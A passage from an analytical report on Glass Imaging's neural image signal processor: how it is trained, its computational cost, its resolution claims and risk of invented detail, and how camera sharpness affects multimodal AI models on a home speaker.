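The clean target has the right colors, no noise and no blur, so training penalizes all three kinds of error at once. For the white edge in the earlier example, the training images include many white edges blurred by the same lens and sampled by the same filters, so the network can adjust to the pattern they leave in the raw data without first making a cyan pixel. The tasks also affect each other. Vishal Vinod of Glass Imaging says in PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Glass Imaging’s Groundbreaking Photo Enhancing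 Tech Different* (2024) that ignoring the lens's blur makes demosaicing less accurate. Similarly, a noise filter that has to preserve edges works better if it allows for how the lens blurs them.

**Running the network on the phone.** Engineers then adapt the network to the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip that runs neural networks efficiently. The software now works in three steps, according to slides by Aggarwal (2026), in *Computational Imaging*. It aligns the frames of a burst, runs the network, and then combines exposures for high dynamic range and adjusts the tones.

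Descriptions of GlassAI as a single pass therefore simplify it a little. Attar told Optics and Photonics News that the network also handles HDR, which conflicts with the slides. In the burst version that Li and colleagues describe, the network also aligns the frames, but tone mapping still comes afterwards. The steps the network handles have probably changed between versions. Leaving tone mapping until last also suits customers. Attar told CXOTalk that phone makers use color to distinguish their products, and that tastes vary by region.

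Glass Imaging can extend the same training to the lens. Aggarwal describes a simulation of the lens, sensor and network that uses the error in the final picture to adjust both the lens's shape and the network's weights. Each change to the lens alters the point spread function, so the simulation has to recompute it every time. She reports that the company's own ray-tracing software does this about 100 times faster than a commercial program.

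### What remains secret

Glass Imaging has published the general structure of its network, the size of its training set in simulation and the order of the main steps. It has not published the design of its lab, the data from real cameras or the exact formula that scores errors during training. For the formula, the paper mentions only "standard supervised image-restoration objectives". Attar called the measuring method part of the company's "secret sauce".

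IPqwery's *Glass Imaging Inc* lists 14 patents and applications, eight in the United States and six international, but none covers the neural ISP or its training. Many are the same invention filed twice. The filings cover rotating reflectors, adjustable apertures, a tilting sensor, and asymmetrical lenses, along with ways to mount them. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after its first filing, so newer ones could still be unpublished.

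If Glass Imaging has no patents on its software, it has protected the software mainly by keeping it secret. A competitor could then legally build something similar from public research, and so could OpenAI have done. In that case, the advantage of buying the company would be that it saved OpenAI time, because the company came with a working lab and people who had already spent years getting the details right.

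### Other ways to build a neural ISP

Glass Imaging trains a separate network for each camera, and its rival Visionary.ai also trains for specific sensors. Visionary.ai's chief executive told PetaPixel's *A Look at the ‘World’s First’ Full AI-Based Image Signal Processor* (2026) that the company was first to run the whole process on an NPU without a hardware ISP. When Glass Imaging showed GlassAI on a Qualcomm chip in 2024, the software worked alongside the chip's ordinary ISP, according to PetaPixel's *Glass Imaging’s Incredible AI Tech Transforms Smartphone Image Quality* (2024). The video version now bypasses the ISP, according to Glass Imaging's *GlassAI Enables Real-Time RAW Video Processing on Snapdragon® 8 Elite* (2026). The two companies' products therefore seem fairly close in design.

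Some researchers want to avoid training for each camera. *Towards Blind Lens Aberration Correction via Large LensLib Pre-training* (2025) trains one network on a large library of lenses to correct lenses it wasn't trained on. This would save the lab work. But a universal network has to infer the blur from the picture itself, where a soft edge may come from the lens or the object. A network trained for one module has much less to infer. For a company like OpenAI, which is reportedly planning a few products in large numbers, that advantage is worth a few days of training per module.

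In *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing*, a paper from Samsung, Afifi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a single large network transfers poorly to new cameras, often needs too much memory and computation for a phone, and is hard to debug. Their design goes back to separate stages, most of which use small neural networks. For example, one network removes noise from the raw data, and others choose the settings for brightness, contrast and color. The complete system has between 0.5 and 3.9 million weights. For a new camera, engineers can replace the parts that depend on the sensor and keep the rest.

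The complaint about size mostly doesn't apply to GlassAI, whose 4.5 million weights are not many more than Samsung's largest version has. The complaint about debugging is more serious. If GlassAI draws a strange texture on brick walls, engineers have no separate sharpening stage to turn down, and the likely fix is to add training data and retrain. The Samsung design, however, needs a separate method for demosaicing and isn't built to undo a particular lens's blur, so it lacks the joint correction that Glass Imaging considers its main advantage.

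### What it costs to run

In 2023, Glass Imaging trained separate networks for low light, bright light and zoom on each camera, Attar told PetaPixel, so a phone with four cameras would have needed twelve. He later told CXOTalk that measurement and training could start on a Monday and finish by Thursday. Aggarwal says the software is ready to ship in one to two weeks, which may include time to adapt it to the chip. Both are shorter than conventional tuning, which takes months.

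Phones usually have molded plastic lenses. *Physics-consistent deep learning for blind aberration recovery in mobile optics* (Jhawar, Tandoc and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flaws of these lenses vary significantly even between units of one model. Lin and colleagues measured such differences between phones of the same make and model, and warn that age and knocks can also change a lens. A network trained on one phone will therefore correct for slightly the wrong blur on another. Li and colleagues leave this variation to future work, a notable gap because the software depends on closely matching the hardware.

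Glass Imaging could train on measurements from many units, and may already do so. The network would then work across the whole range of units but correct each phone a little less precisely. A factory could also measure every unit. If each measurement took five minutes, the 30 million phones that Kuo forecasts for OpenAI over two years would require about 140 measuring stations running around the clock. A large manufacturer could do this, but it could not feasibly train 30 million networks. It would be more realistic to train one network that takes each phone's blur measurements as an extra input.

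Another possibility is to estimate a lens's flaws from a single blurred picture, as software by Jhawar and colleagues does. Correcting pictures with these estimates worked almost as well as using the true values. However, they tested this on simulated blur from 109 phone lens designs and have yet to validate it on real phones.

**Computation.** The network of Li and colleagues needs about 0.9 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per megapixel (each is one multiplication and one addition). The burst version needs 1.1 trillion. At 0.9 trillion, the totals work out as follows:

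| Job | Megapixels processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 12-megapixel photo | 12 | 11 trillion |
| 50-megapixel photo | 50 | 45 trillion |
| 200-megapixel photo | 200 | 180 trillion |
| One second of 4K video at 30 frames a second | 249 | 224 trillion |

Attar told PetaPixel in 2023 that processing a 12-megapixel picture took about half a second on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. The phone showed a rough version first and finished the picture in the background, so the user could keep shooting. If the network used then was as large as the 2026 one, the phone's chip was performing about 22 trillion operations a second.

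**Video** at that quality would need ten times as much. The chip also has to finish each frame in 33 milliseconds and keep up that pace until the recording ends. Small differences in how the network treats successive frames can show up as flicker. Glass Imaging announced in January 2026 that its video version was ready for production and had run at 4K and 30 frames a second on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. That chip is newer, but probably not ten times faster, so the video network is most likely much smaller per pixel than the one for photos. If so, the quality that the company reports for photos may not carry over to video.

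**Heat and power use** are the least documented drawbacks. Glass Imaging says the video version avoids "excessive battery drain" but gives no figures for power, temperature or how long a phone can keep recording. Chips slow down when they get hot, so a short demonstration is weak evidence of how the software would handle a ten-minute video. Attar told CXOTalk that running an NPU for a second uses less power than running conventional algorithms on a phone's main or graphics processor for the same time. That is plausible, but his comparison left out the dedicated circuits that do much of the work in ordinary ISPs.

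A device for an AI assistant may not need continuous video. A speaker that processed one 1-megapixel picture every second with the photo network would need 0.9 trillion operations a second, about 0.4% of the load for 4K video.

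## How well does the software work, and does it invent detail?

GlassAI probably makes pictures from small cameras considerably sharper, but most of the evidence comes from Glass Imaging itself. The company's claim that the software invents no detail is too strong, because no software can recover detail that the lens didn't let through.

| Date | Who ran the test | Hardware | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
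| Early 2024 | DXOMARK, with software from Glass Imaging | Motorola Edge 40 Pro | The same phone without GlassAI |
| October 2024 | Glass Imaging, live on stage | Qualcomm reference phone | iPhone 16 Pro Max |
| January 2026 | Glass Imaging, on video | Qualcomm reference phone | Ordinary processing, and a longer lens |
| March 2026 | Glass Imaging, in slides | iPhone 16 Pro Max and Xiaomi Mix 4 | The same phones without GlassAI, and an iPhone 17 Pro Max |
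| 2026 | Independent reviewers | Honor 600 | No version without GlassAI |
| June 2026 | Glass Imaging | Simulated cameras | A simulated conventional ISP |

### The Motorola tests

DXOMARK, a French company that scores phone cameras, ran the only outside test that compared one phone with and without the software. It found that GlassAI raised the Motorola's telephoto score by 50 points, nearly doubling it, according to PetaPixel's *Google Ventures Backs Company Making Smartphones as Good as ‘Real’ Cameras* (2024). The score must therefore have risen from a little over 50 to a little over 100. The phone entered the top 15 in DXOMARK's database and beat the iPhone 15 Pro Max on telephoto quality. DXOMARK's chief executive, Frédéric Guichard, also reported less noise indoors and outdoors.

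DXOMARK's *Motorola Edge 40 Pro*, a review of the standard phone, lists limited long-range zoom among its weaknesses, so a phone with a better telephoto camera would probably have gained less from GlassAI. The result is also nearly three years old, and both GlassAI and the phones it competes with have changed since then.

### Zoom on the Honor 600

The Honor 600 zooms by cropping the picture from its main camera, and GlassAI processes the result. Reviewers liked the zoom at low settings but disagreed about where it starts to fail. Altmeyer (2026) found in *HONOR 600 review* that 2x worked surprisingly well but quality dropped quickly beyond it. TechRadar's *‘An impressive phone that punches above its price’* praised a 4x photo of a building in Bath for its crisp balcony railings and stonework. Pinoy Techno Guide found 4x usable but softer than 2x. Expert Reviews advised against going much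 past 10x and called pictures near the 30x limit smudgy and pixellated.

A 4x zoom keeps a sixteenth of the picture, which leaves 12.5 million of the sensor's 200 million pixels, just enough for an ordinary 12.5-megapixel photo. At 10x only 2 million pixels are left, and at 30x about 220,000, so software has to fill in most of the photo.

The reviews don't show what GlassAI contributes on its own. Honor advertises a separate feature, AI Super Zoom 2.0, that uses cloud-based algorithms to make distant scenes clearer. TechRadar's reviewer saw "AI superzoom" straighten wobbly lines and enhance blurry textures at 8x to 12x, but that was probably at least partly Honor's own software. The reviewer still found the pictures much less clean than those from an optical zoom.

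A side-by-side test with the previous model, the Honor 400, would help show how well the software works, because Expert Reviews describes the two phones' cameras as the same. But the chips differ, and the older phone would need to process photos without GlassAI. Expert Reviews complained that the new phone had no camera updates, so its reviewer evidently didn't see the software as a big upgrade.

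Riley reports that Honor uses GlassAI across the 600 series, which may include the Honor 600 Pro. The Pro has a telephoto lens, but Gizmochina found heavy smudging and false edges in its 10x photos when comparing it with Samsung's Galaxy S25 Ultra.

### Glass Imaging's own demonstrations

At Qualcomm's October 2024 event in Hawaii, Glass Imaging took pictures live with a reference phone and compared them with pictures from an iPhone 16 Pro Max. PetaPixel called the results remarkable. But the two phones had different cameras, so the results can't be attributed to the software alone.

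Aggarwal's March 2026 slides make a fairer comparison. They show an iPhone 16 Pro Max at 15x zoom with and without GlassAI, next to the newer iPhone 17 Pro Max. They also show pictures with and without the software from a Xiaomi Mix 4, whose selfie camera sits behind the screen. However, Glass Imaging chose the pictures and gave no scores.

Glass Imaging compared video from a camera with a 2x optical zoom, with and without GlassAI, using a 3x optical zoom camera for reference. It says the 2x camera with GlassAI showed more detail than the 3x camera. The 3x lens makes everything 1.5 times larger on the sensor, so if the sensors were the same, GlassAI would have had to resolve detail at least 1.5 times finer to show more detail. The claim is plausible, but a promotional video is weak evidence for it.

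The claim that GlassAI improves camera performance tenfold, which Optics and Photonics News attributed to the company in June 2025, is the least useful because it comes without a test or a unit. Attar had earlier said image quality was "up 10x" in Digital Trends' *New A.I. system could upgrade smartphone cameras*, but he was describing the company's original redesigned camera as well as the AI. The tenfold figure for GlassAI may therefore have included gains from the hardware. If it refers to resolution, it contradicts Glass Imaging's own research, in which the neural ISP resolves at most about 3.6 times as much detail as conventional processing.

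### Did resolution rise by more than 50%?

In June 2026, Rao told PetaPixel that the company's software had improved resolution by over 50% as pixels shrank from 0.75 to 0.35 microns, while a conventional ISP "largely stalled". The measure was MTF50, the fineness at which photographed stripes show only half of their true contrast. Its unit is cycles per millimeter on the sensor, where one cycle is a light stripe and a dark one.

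The paper by Li and colleagues, from the same month, has matching numbers. They come from simulated cameras in bright light:

| Simulated camera | Conventional, horizontal | Conventional, vertical | Neural, horizontal | Neural, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75-micron pixels, f/3.55 | 163 | 159 | 482 | 477 |
| 0.35-micron pixels, f/1.66 | 244 | 248 | 603 | 745 |
| Increase | 50% | 56% | 25% | 56% |

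Rao's figure is correct for one direction only. The horizontal gain was 25%, and the conventional ISP improved by at least as much in percentage terms, so it did not stall on this measure. It nearly stalled on LPIPS, a score for how different a picture looks from the original, improving by only 10% as pixels shrank while the neural ISP improved by 38%.

The neural ISP resolved about 2.5 to 3.6 times as much detail as the conventional one, depending on the pixel size and the direction. But the conventional ISP filled in missing colors by simple averaging, which works badly on a sensor whose pixels share colors in blocks of 16, and it left the text on a test chart essentially unreadable. A phone maker would be unlikely to ship such an ISP, so the advantage over a good commercial one is probably smaller.

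Li and colleagues also compared GlassAI with two published networks that merge bursts of frames, Burstormer and BurstM. In a simulated dark scene, GlassAI reached 621 cycles per millimeter horizontally and 688 vertically, while the better of the other two reached 275 and 285. They attribute the gap to training for a specific camera. But they retrained only a small part at the front of each competing network, so the rest was never trained to correct this lens's blur. Retraining the whole networks would have been a fairer test.

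**Checking the claim against optics.** Diffraction puts a hard limit on the detail that a lens can pass, which depends on the wavelength $\lambda$ and the f-number $N$:

$$f_{\text{max}} = \frac{1}{\lambda N}$$

For 0.55-micron green light and an f/1.8 lens, the limit is about 1,010 cycles per millimeter. The limit applies to large cameras too. Imatest, which makes software for testing image quality, advises using f/22 on a Canon EOS-40D only when sharpness can be sacrificed. At f/22, the formula gives 83 cycles per millimeter.

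The sensor also limits detail, because it needs at least two pixels to record one cycle. Pixels of 0.75 microns can record up to 667 cycles per millimeter, and pixels of 0.35 microns up to 1,429. An f/1.8 lens limits detail to 1,010, so shrinking the pixels behind it would increase the finest recordable detail by about 51%. That would put "over 50%" suspiciously close to the physical maximum.

But f/1.8 is only an assumption, and the simulated cameras used other values. Li and colleagues widened the lens opening from f/3.55 to f/1.66 as the pixels shrank. This raised the lens's limit from 512 to 1,095 cycles per millimeter (114%), so a gain of 56% is well within what optics allows. Much of that gain therefore depends on the wider lens, not on smaller pixels alone.

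Two other things change the ceiling:

- **Color filters.** The simulated sensor's color pattern repeats every eight pixels, so it samples each color much more coarsely than 667 cycles per millimeter suggests. Smaller pixels can therefore help even when the lens stays the same. In a test with the lens fixed at f/2.6, the simple calculation allows a gain of only about 5%, yet the neural ISP's LPIPS score improved by a third. Part of this could be an artifact, since the authors compared each camera with a reference picture at its own pixel size.
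- **The choice of measure.** MTF50 records where contrast falls to half, and detail continues beyond that point. Sharpening can raise MTF50 without adding any finer detail, so a ceiling on the finest detail doesn't strictly limit it.

### When can software recover detail?

A lens weakens fine detail gradually before blocking it completely. For a perfect lens, the share of contrast that gets through is

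$$C(s) = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arccos s - s\sqrt{1-s^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the fineness of the stripes as a fraction of the lens's limit. At half the limit, 39% of the contrast gets through. At the limit, none does.

The Honor 600's f/1.9 lens can in theory resolve at most about 957 cycles per millimeter in green light. To fill a 12.5-megapixel photo with real detail at 2x zoom, the camera has to capture stripes as fine as 446 cycles per millimeter, and a perfect lens would pass 43% of their contrast. At 4x, the figure rises to 893 cycles per millimeter, and a perfect lens would pass only about 2% of the contrast. A real lens passes less. This could be why reviewers agreed about 2x but disagreed about 4x.

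Software can restore a weak signal if it stands out from the noise. In bright light, with about 3,200 photons per pixel, random noise is around 1.8% of the brightness, so a 2% signal is barely larger than the noise in a single pixel. A network can still find a long row of regular stripes by combining hundreds of pixels. An eyelash covers far fewer pixels, so its finest detail may be lost.

This affects the resolution figures because Li and colleagues used simulated regular stripes to measure MTF50, the frequency at which an image retains half the true contrast. With 0.75-micron pixels, the neural ISP reached 482 cycles per millimeter, or 94% of the lens's limit. At that frequency, a perfect lens would pass only about 2% of the contrast in green light, though more in blue. The network must have amplified a very faint signal, and it would probably do worse on irregular subjects such as hair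 or handwriting.

Where no usable signal gets through, the network can only rely on what was typical in its training pictures. Suppose a point in the scene was equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and the blur has erased the difference. A network trained to minimize squared error does best by outputting gray (0.5), which always gives an error of 0.25. Outputting black or white would look sharper but be wrong half the time, with an average error of 0.5. Training for accuracy therefore favors blur where the signal is lost, while training for realistic pictures favors invented detail.

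Accuracy doesn't fully prevent false pictures either. If nine out of ten similar points in the training pictures were white, the network's most accurate output would be 0.9, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a real black speck at that point would almost disappear.

### Does GlassAI invent detail?

Glass Imaging has often denied that its software invents detail. In 2024 Bishop said the results had "no hallucinatory effects", and in 2026 Rao told PetaPixel that the software recovers "genuine detail" that the optics captured. The founders were more careful on CXOTalk. Attar acknowledged that filling in a pixel's missing colors is "making up information" on a small scale, and he called the line between this and generative AI "totally a gray area". He said the company tries to be as little generative as possible.

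The simulations give some support for that weaker claim. Li and colleagues say they trained the network not to add features beyond the detectable signal. Near the finest detail that the pixels can record, contrast falls off more sharply in the network's output than in the conventional ISP's, whereas a network that freely invented texture would tend to keep contrast high there. The network also produces smoother pictures in dim light, roughly as it should if it depends on the signal. With 0.35-micron pixels, vertical resolution fell from 745 to 655 cycles per millimeter when the simulated light dropped, and merging ten frames raised it to 688.

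GlassAI's pictures were also closer to the originals, on average, than the conventional ISP's. In the single-frame dark test, their mean squared error was about 63% lower. But a low average error doesn't rule out rare, serious mistakes. If the network turned a 3 into an 8 on a distant license plate, only a few dozen pixels would change and the score would hardly move.

Outside checks have been informal. In 2024 a PetaPixel reporter watched the company photograph its headquarters from a drone and process the picture, and judged by eye that everything from wrinkles on faces to bumps on the roof was real. Convincing invented detail would pass the same test. Attar described a better method to CXOTalk, which is to photograph a business card on a wall and then walk up to it and check the text.

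Text is especially useful for checking whether the software invents detail, because a wrong letter is easy to spot. Vinod has criticized diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, for turning text into meaningless shapes that resemble characters. Li and colleagues report that GlassAI made a chart of Latin and East Asian characters legible at every pixel size, but they don't give an error count. Random strings of letters and digits would be the hardest test, since a network couldn't get them right by guessing common words.

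Conventional processing also creates false detail. In the simulated line charts, it produced moiré, false bands that appear when stripes are too fine for the sensor. GlassAI removed most of them, so it may well be more accurate than conventional processing in good light and at moderate zoom. The risk of invented detail is greatest in dim scenes and at long zoom, particularly for small text and distant faces, where a few wrong pixels can change what a picture seems to show.

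## What does a camera add to an AI device, and do sharper images help?

A camera lets an assistant find out what its user is holding, pointing at or looking for, which a microphone mostly can't do. Sharper pictures help it read small or distant text, but only if the device sends the model a close crop or the full-size frame. Even with a perfect camera, current models would still make many of the mistakes they now make with pictures.

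### What a microphone misses

A mother picks up a pot of yogurt, nods toward one of her two daughters and asks the speaker on the kitchen counter, "Can she have this?" If the speaker has only a microphone, it can transcribe the question correctly but can't answer it, because the sound doesn't reveal what "this" is, what the label lists, or that the nod was toward the daughter with a nut allergy. The assistant could ask, but the mother would then have to name the girl and read out the ingredients, and by then she would know the answer herself.

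With a camera, the assistant could follow the nod, recognize the pot and read the label. A camera adds less to working out who is speaking, because software can already tell the members of a household apart by voice, and a device with several microphones can estimate where a voice comes from. It would help mainly when two children sound alike or when the voice is coming from a television. A camera would also let someone stop the music with a gesture instead of shouting over it. It could help the device notice nearly silent events, such as a toddler climbing toward the stove, but is less necessary for loud ones, such as a smoke alarm.

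Remembering where things are is the hardest use to provide, because the camera has to stay on all day. The device can answer the yogurt question by taking a picture when someone asks, but it can answer "Where did I leave my keys?" only if the camera recorded the keys earlier, before anyone knew it would matter.

The best evidence of demand is for reading labels. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who already use AI to describe pictures. About two-thirds said they mostly or always rely on AI alone to read food labels, identify toiletries or identify an unknown item at home. More than 45% said the same about medicine labels, even though several of the tools warn against it. Only 37% said the same about checking for allergens.

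Their caution is understandable, since one respondent's AI tool had identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is very allergic to peaches. Sighted buyers have less to gain from a camera because they can usually read a label faster than they can ask about it. It is mostly a convenience when their hands are full or the print is tiny.

Two-thirds of respondents said that taking a good photo was the hardest part, and most needed two or three attempts. With a camera-equipped speaker on a counter, someone would still have to turn the label toward the lens, but the speaker could give spoken directions while the person moves the packet. Several respondents asked for this kind of live help.

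### How a frame becomes an answer

A picture goes through five steps between the camera and the reply:

1. **Capture.** The sensor records raw data.
2. **Processing.** The ISP, which could be GlassAI, turns it into a picture.
3. **Shrinking.** The device or OpenAI's servers may reduce the picture to fewer pixels.
4. **Division.** Software covers the picture with a grid of squares. Each square becomes a visual token, the unit in which the model receives the picture.
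5. **Reply.** The model processes the visual tokens together with the words of the question and writes its answer.

OpenAI doesn't publish the internal design of its models. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a network called a vision encoder converts the picture into tokens and a second, smaller network translates these into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then works only from the tokens, so it can't recover a letter that disappeared when the picture was shrunk.

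OpenAI's guide for developers explains the shrinking and division in detail. Most of its recent models use squares of 32 by 32 pixels. For a picture $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, the number of squares is

$$\left\lceil \frac{w}{32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{h}{32} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A frame of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. OpenAI then multiplies by 1.2 for billing, which gives 1,229.

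Developers can choose how much the servers shrink a picture. For GPT-6 Astra, the "low" setting fits it inside 512 by 512 pixels, and "high" allows up to 2,500 squares. The "original" setting keeps almost any picture at full size, but the servers reject pictures that need more than 30,000 squares.

A change in the default image resolution favors better cameras. With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the servers reduce a frame of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,024 by 768, even at the high-detail setting. GPT-6 Astra receives all 4,000 by 3,000 pixels unless the developer asks for fewer. For an image of a whole room, a sharper lens would have made little difference with GPT-4.1 but could make a real difference with GPT-6 Astra.

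### What it costs to keep watching

At one frame a second, an hour of 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images would use about 3.7 million tokens (3,600 frames × 1,024 tokens), or 4.4 million after the billing multiplier. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives a cost of $0.004916 per frame at $4 per million tokens, or about $17.70 an hour. The fees would exceed the price of a $350 speaker in 20 hours.

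OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below its list prices, but even at a tenth of the list price, watching for 16 hours a day would cost about $850 a month for each speaker. The low setting would cut this by three-quarters, but the remaining cost would still be far too high for a device that people buy once. Each request is also limited to 1,500 images, so the model couldn't process more than 25 minutes of these frames at once.

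Occasional pictures are cheap. Thirty questions a day, with one frame each, would cost about 15 cents at list prices. *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, a guide from OpenRouter, which sells access to many AI models, notes that the detail setting affects the final bill much less than the text the model writes. This is true of a device that takes a picture when someone asks a question, but not of one that constantly watches for someone's keys.

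So the device has to choose when to analyze an image. The simplest trigger is a spoken question, especially one containing a word like "this" or "that". Another is movement in the scene. With very little computation, a small program on the device can subtract each frame from the previous one and discard it if almost nothing has moved. If 200 frames a day passed this filter, analyzing them would cost about $1 at list prices. The assistant could then store a short note such as "keys on the windowsill, 8:40" and delete the picture.

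So the device would probably run the camera, the ISP, the motion check and perhaps a small network that finds faces and hands, while the cloud would run the large model that answers. OpenAI has not said how its speaker will divide these jobs. But its largest models almost certainly won't fit on a chip in a speaker that costs a few hundred dollars, so the speaker would have to send most difficult questions about a picture to the cloud. Cropping pictures on the device would reduce the cost and improve privacy, since the pictures OpenAI receives would show less of the room.

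### Where sharpness matters

Suppose the speaker's camera takes pictures 4,000 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view. At a distance of 2 meters, it covers a strip of the room this wide:

$$2 \times 2 \times \tan 35^\circ \approx 2.8 \text{ meters}$$

Each millimeter gets about 1.4 pixels, so a letter 3 millimeters tall is about 4 pixels tall in the picture. A capital E needs at least five rows of pixels to show its three bars and the two gaps between them, so even the full-size picture is slightly too coarse for reading at that distance. If the servers shrink it to 1,024 pixels wide, the letter is about one pixel tall, so an E looks the same as an O.

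The table applies GPT-6 Astra's rules and the $4 price to one frame of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels:

| What the model receives | Tokens billed | Cost | Height of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame, low detail | 231 | 0.09 cents | 0.5 pixels |
| Whole frame, shrunk to 1,024 pixels wide | 922 | 0.4 cents | 1.1 pixels |
| Whole frame, high detail | Just under 3,000 | 1.2 cents | 2 pixels |
| Whole frame, original size | 14,100 | 5.6 cents | 4.3 pixels |
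| Crop of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from the original | 1,229 | 0.5 cents | 4.3 pixels |

The crop keeps every pixel of the letter but uses less than a tenth of the tokens the whole frame would, and at 2 meters it still covers an area 72 centimeters across. The device could first send a low-detail overview, have the model locate the packet, and then send only that area at full size. Together, the two images would use about 1,460 tokens. The main weakness is that the model may pick the wrong area from the overview, in which case the sharp crop would miss the packet.

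Shrinking also removes most of the benefit of a better lens or ISP, so a better camera and an ordinary one would produce almost the same tokens. Going from 4,000 pixels across to 1,024 merges about 15 pixels into one. If an ordinary ISP leaves edges three pixels wide and a better one leaves them one pixel wide, both end up narrower than a single pixel in the smaller image. Merging 15 pixels also cuts random noise by a factor of nearly four, so shrinking itself does much of the noise reduction.

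If the image is cropped, the better ISP can make a real difference. But a user could match even the gain of 2.5 to 3.6 times from Glass Imaging's simulations by moving the packet from 2 meters away to between 55 and 80 centimeters. People will naturally do this with a label, but they can't with a street sign seen through glasses or a note on the far wall.

Close up, the crop still matters more than the optics. At a distance of 30 centimeters, the camera captures a width of 42 centimeters, and a 1.5-millimeter letter in an ingredient list is about 14 pixels tall, enough to read comfortably. Shrinking the frame to 1,024 pixels wide reduces the letter to fewer than four pixels. OpenRouter saw this effect when it compared low and automatic detail on 1,730 visual questions. On pictures with a lot of text, models that answer without a reasoning stage were less accurate at low detail.

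A wide lens makes the problem worse, but a home speaker needs one because people stand all around it. Widening the view from 70 to 110 degrees would halve the number of pixels on each letter. OpenAI also warns that its models perform poorly on panoramic and fisheye pictures, so the device would have to straighten the picture before sending it. In the same guide, OpenAI advises developers to enlarge small text and lists rotated text as a weakness. People often show a packet to a camera sideways or upside down.

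### How blur, noise and darkness affect the models

Real photographs show a large effect. Garg and colleagues took 1,859 pictures of household products from a collection of photos by blind people and asked four models to name the product, brand and variety. They checked all 7,436 answers by hand. The share of correct answers fell sharply when a photo had faults:

| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
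|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Several faults | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Blur hurt GPT-4.1's performance more than any other single fault, which seems to support buying better imaging software. But bad framing was more common, affecting at least 770 of the 1,130 faulty photos compared with at least 592 for blur, and no ISP can restore a brand name that was outside the picture. Much of the blur in handheld photos also comes from hand movement or badly missed focus, while GlassAI mainly corrects flaws in the lens.

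The clear and faulty photos show different products, so some of the gap may come from harder subjects in the faulty photos. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably cope better. Garg and colleagues had too few dark photos to measure the effect of poor light.

Controlled experiments avoid the first problem by damaging copies of the same picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of distortion, most of them at three strengths, and tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion weights. Nine of the models supply the main results. On 869 questions that depend heavily on the picture, some mild distortions did more harm than severe ones of another kind:

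- **Darkening.** Severe darkening lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average.
- **Photon noise.** Strong noise of the kind that sensors produce in dim light cost Google's Gemma model 12.9 points and the Qwen models about 5.
- **Loss of pixels.** Severe shrinking cost the InternVL models 9.7 points and the Qwen models 4.9.
- **Glass blur.** A mild version of this effect, which imitates a view through textured glass, cost 8.1 points.
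- **Enlarging and warping.** The worst cases lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

The noise test is closer than the darkening test to what a small camera would record in a living room at night. Darkening a finished picture in software lowers the signal and the noise together, whereas a dim room makes the picture noisier. The darkening result therefore doesn't show that models work well with pictures taken in the dark. A speaker has an advantage over a phone in dim light because it sits still and can collect light for longer, at least when the people in front of it aren't moving.

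Glass blur is also a poor model of a soft lens, because it scrambles the positions of nearby pixels. The mild version sometimes did more harm than the strong one. Saxena and colleagues suspect that scrambling disrupts the small squares into which the encoder divides a picture. If they are right, a device maker should worry at least as much about how its software resizes pictures as about the lens.

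The encoder's design probably matters too. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models compressed to run on small devices. It suggests that encoders with a fixed input size lose fine detail to blur more easily than those that process a picture at several scales. This is a hypothesis, because the models it compares also differ in size and numerical precision.

Ordinary blur makes it harder for AI models to read text in images. Xing and colleagues tested three small open models with five kinds of image damage. The strongest, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, scored 77.9 on questions about text in clean photos, 65.5 with noise, 61.4 with motion blur and 54.2 when the photos were out of focus.

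They also found that some scores rose on damaged pictures, which they call a "visual-quality paradox". LLaVA-1.5, for instance, gained about one point on a set of visual math problems, but it had got only 23% of them right to begin with. Qwen, which had got 62% right, lost five points when the pictures had motion blur and gained nothing from any type of damage. The paradox may arise largely because some models were hardly using the pictures.

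More relevant to Glass Imaging is what happened when Xing and colleagues repaired the pictures first, using NAFNet, a general network for removing noise and blur. On text questions, Qwen recovered a little over half of what it had lost to motion blur and about a third of what it had lost to noise. It recovered nothing on out-of-focus pictures. (On one science test, repair lowered Qwen's score on picture questions to exactly zero for every kind of damage. That is far worse than guessing, so it looks like a fault in the test.)

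GlassAI could well do better than NAFNet, because Glass Imaging trains it on a known lens and it works from raw data. But nobody appears to have published a test of its pictures with a multimodal model, and the company's scores for resolution and likeness don't measure how well such a model can interpret them. A useful test would process the same raw frames with GlassAI and with a good commercial ISP, then compare how well a model reads the text in each version.

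### Mistakes that a better camera wouldn't fix

Models often misread clear pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar questions. One asks how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer every question in a group correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. The best score under this rule was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

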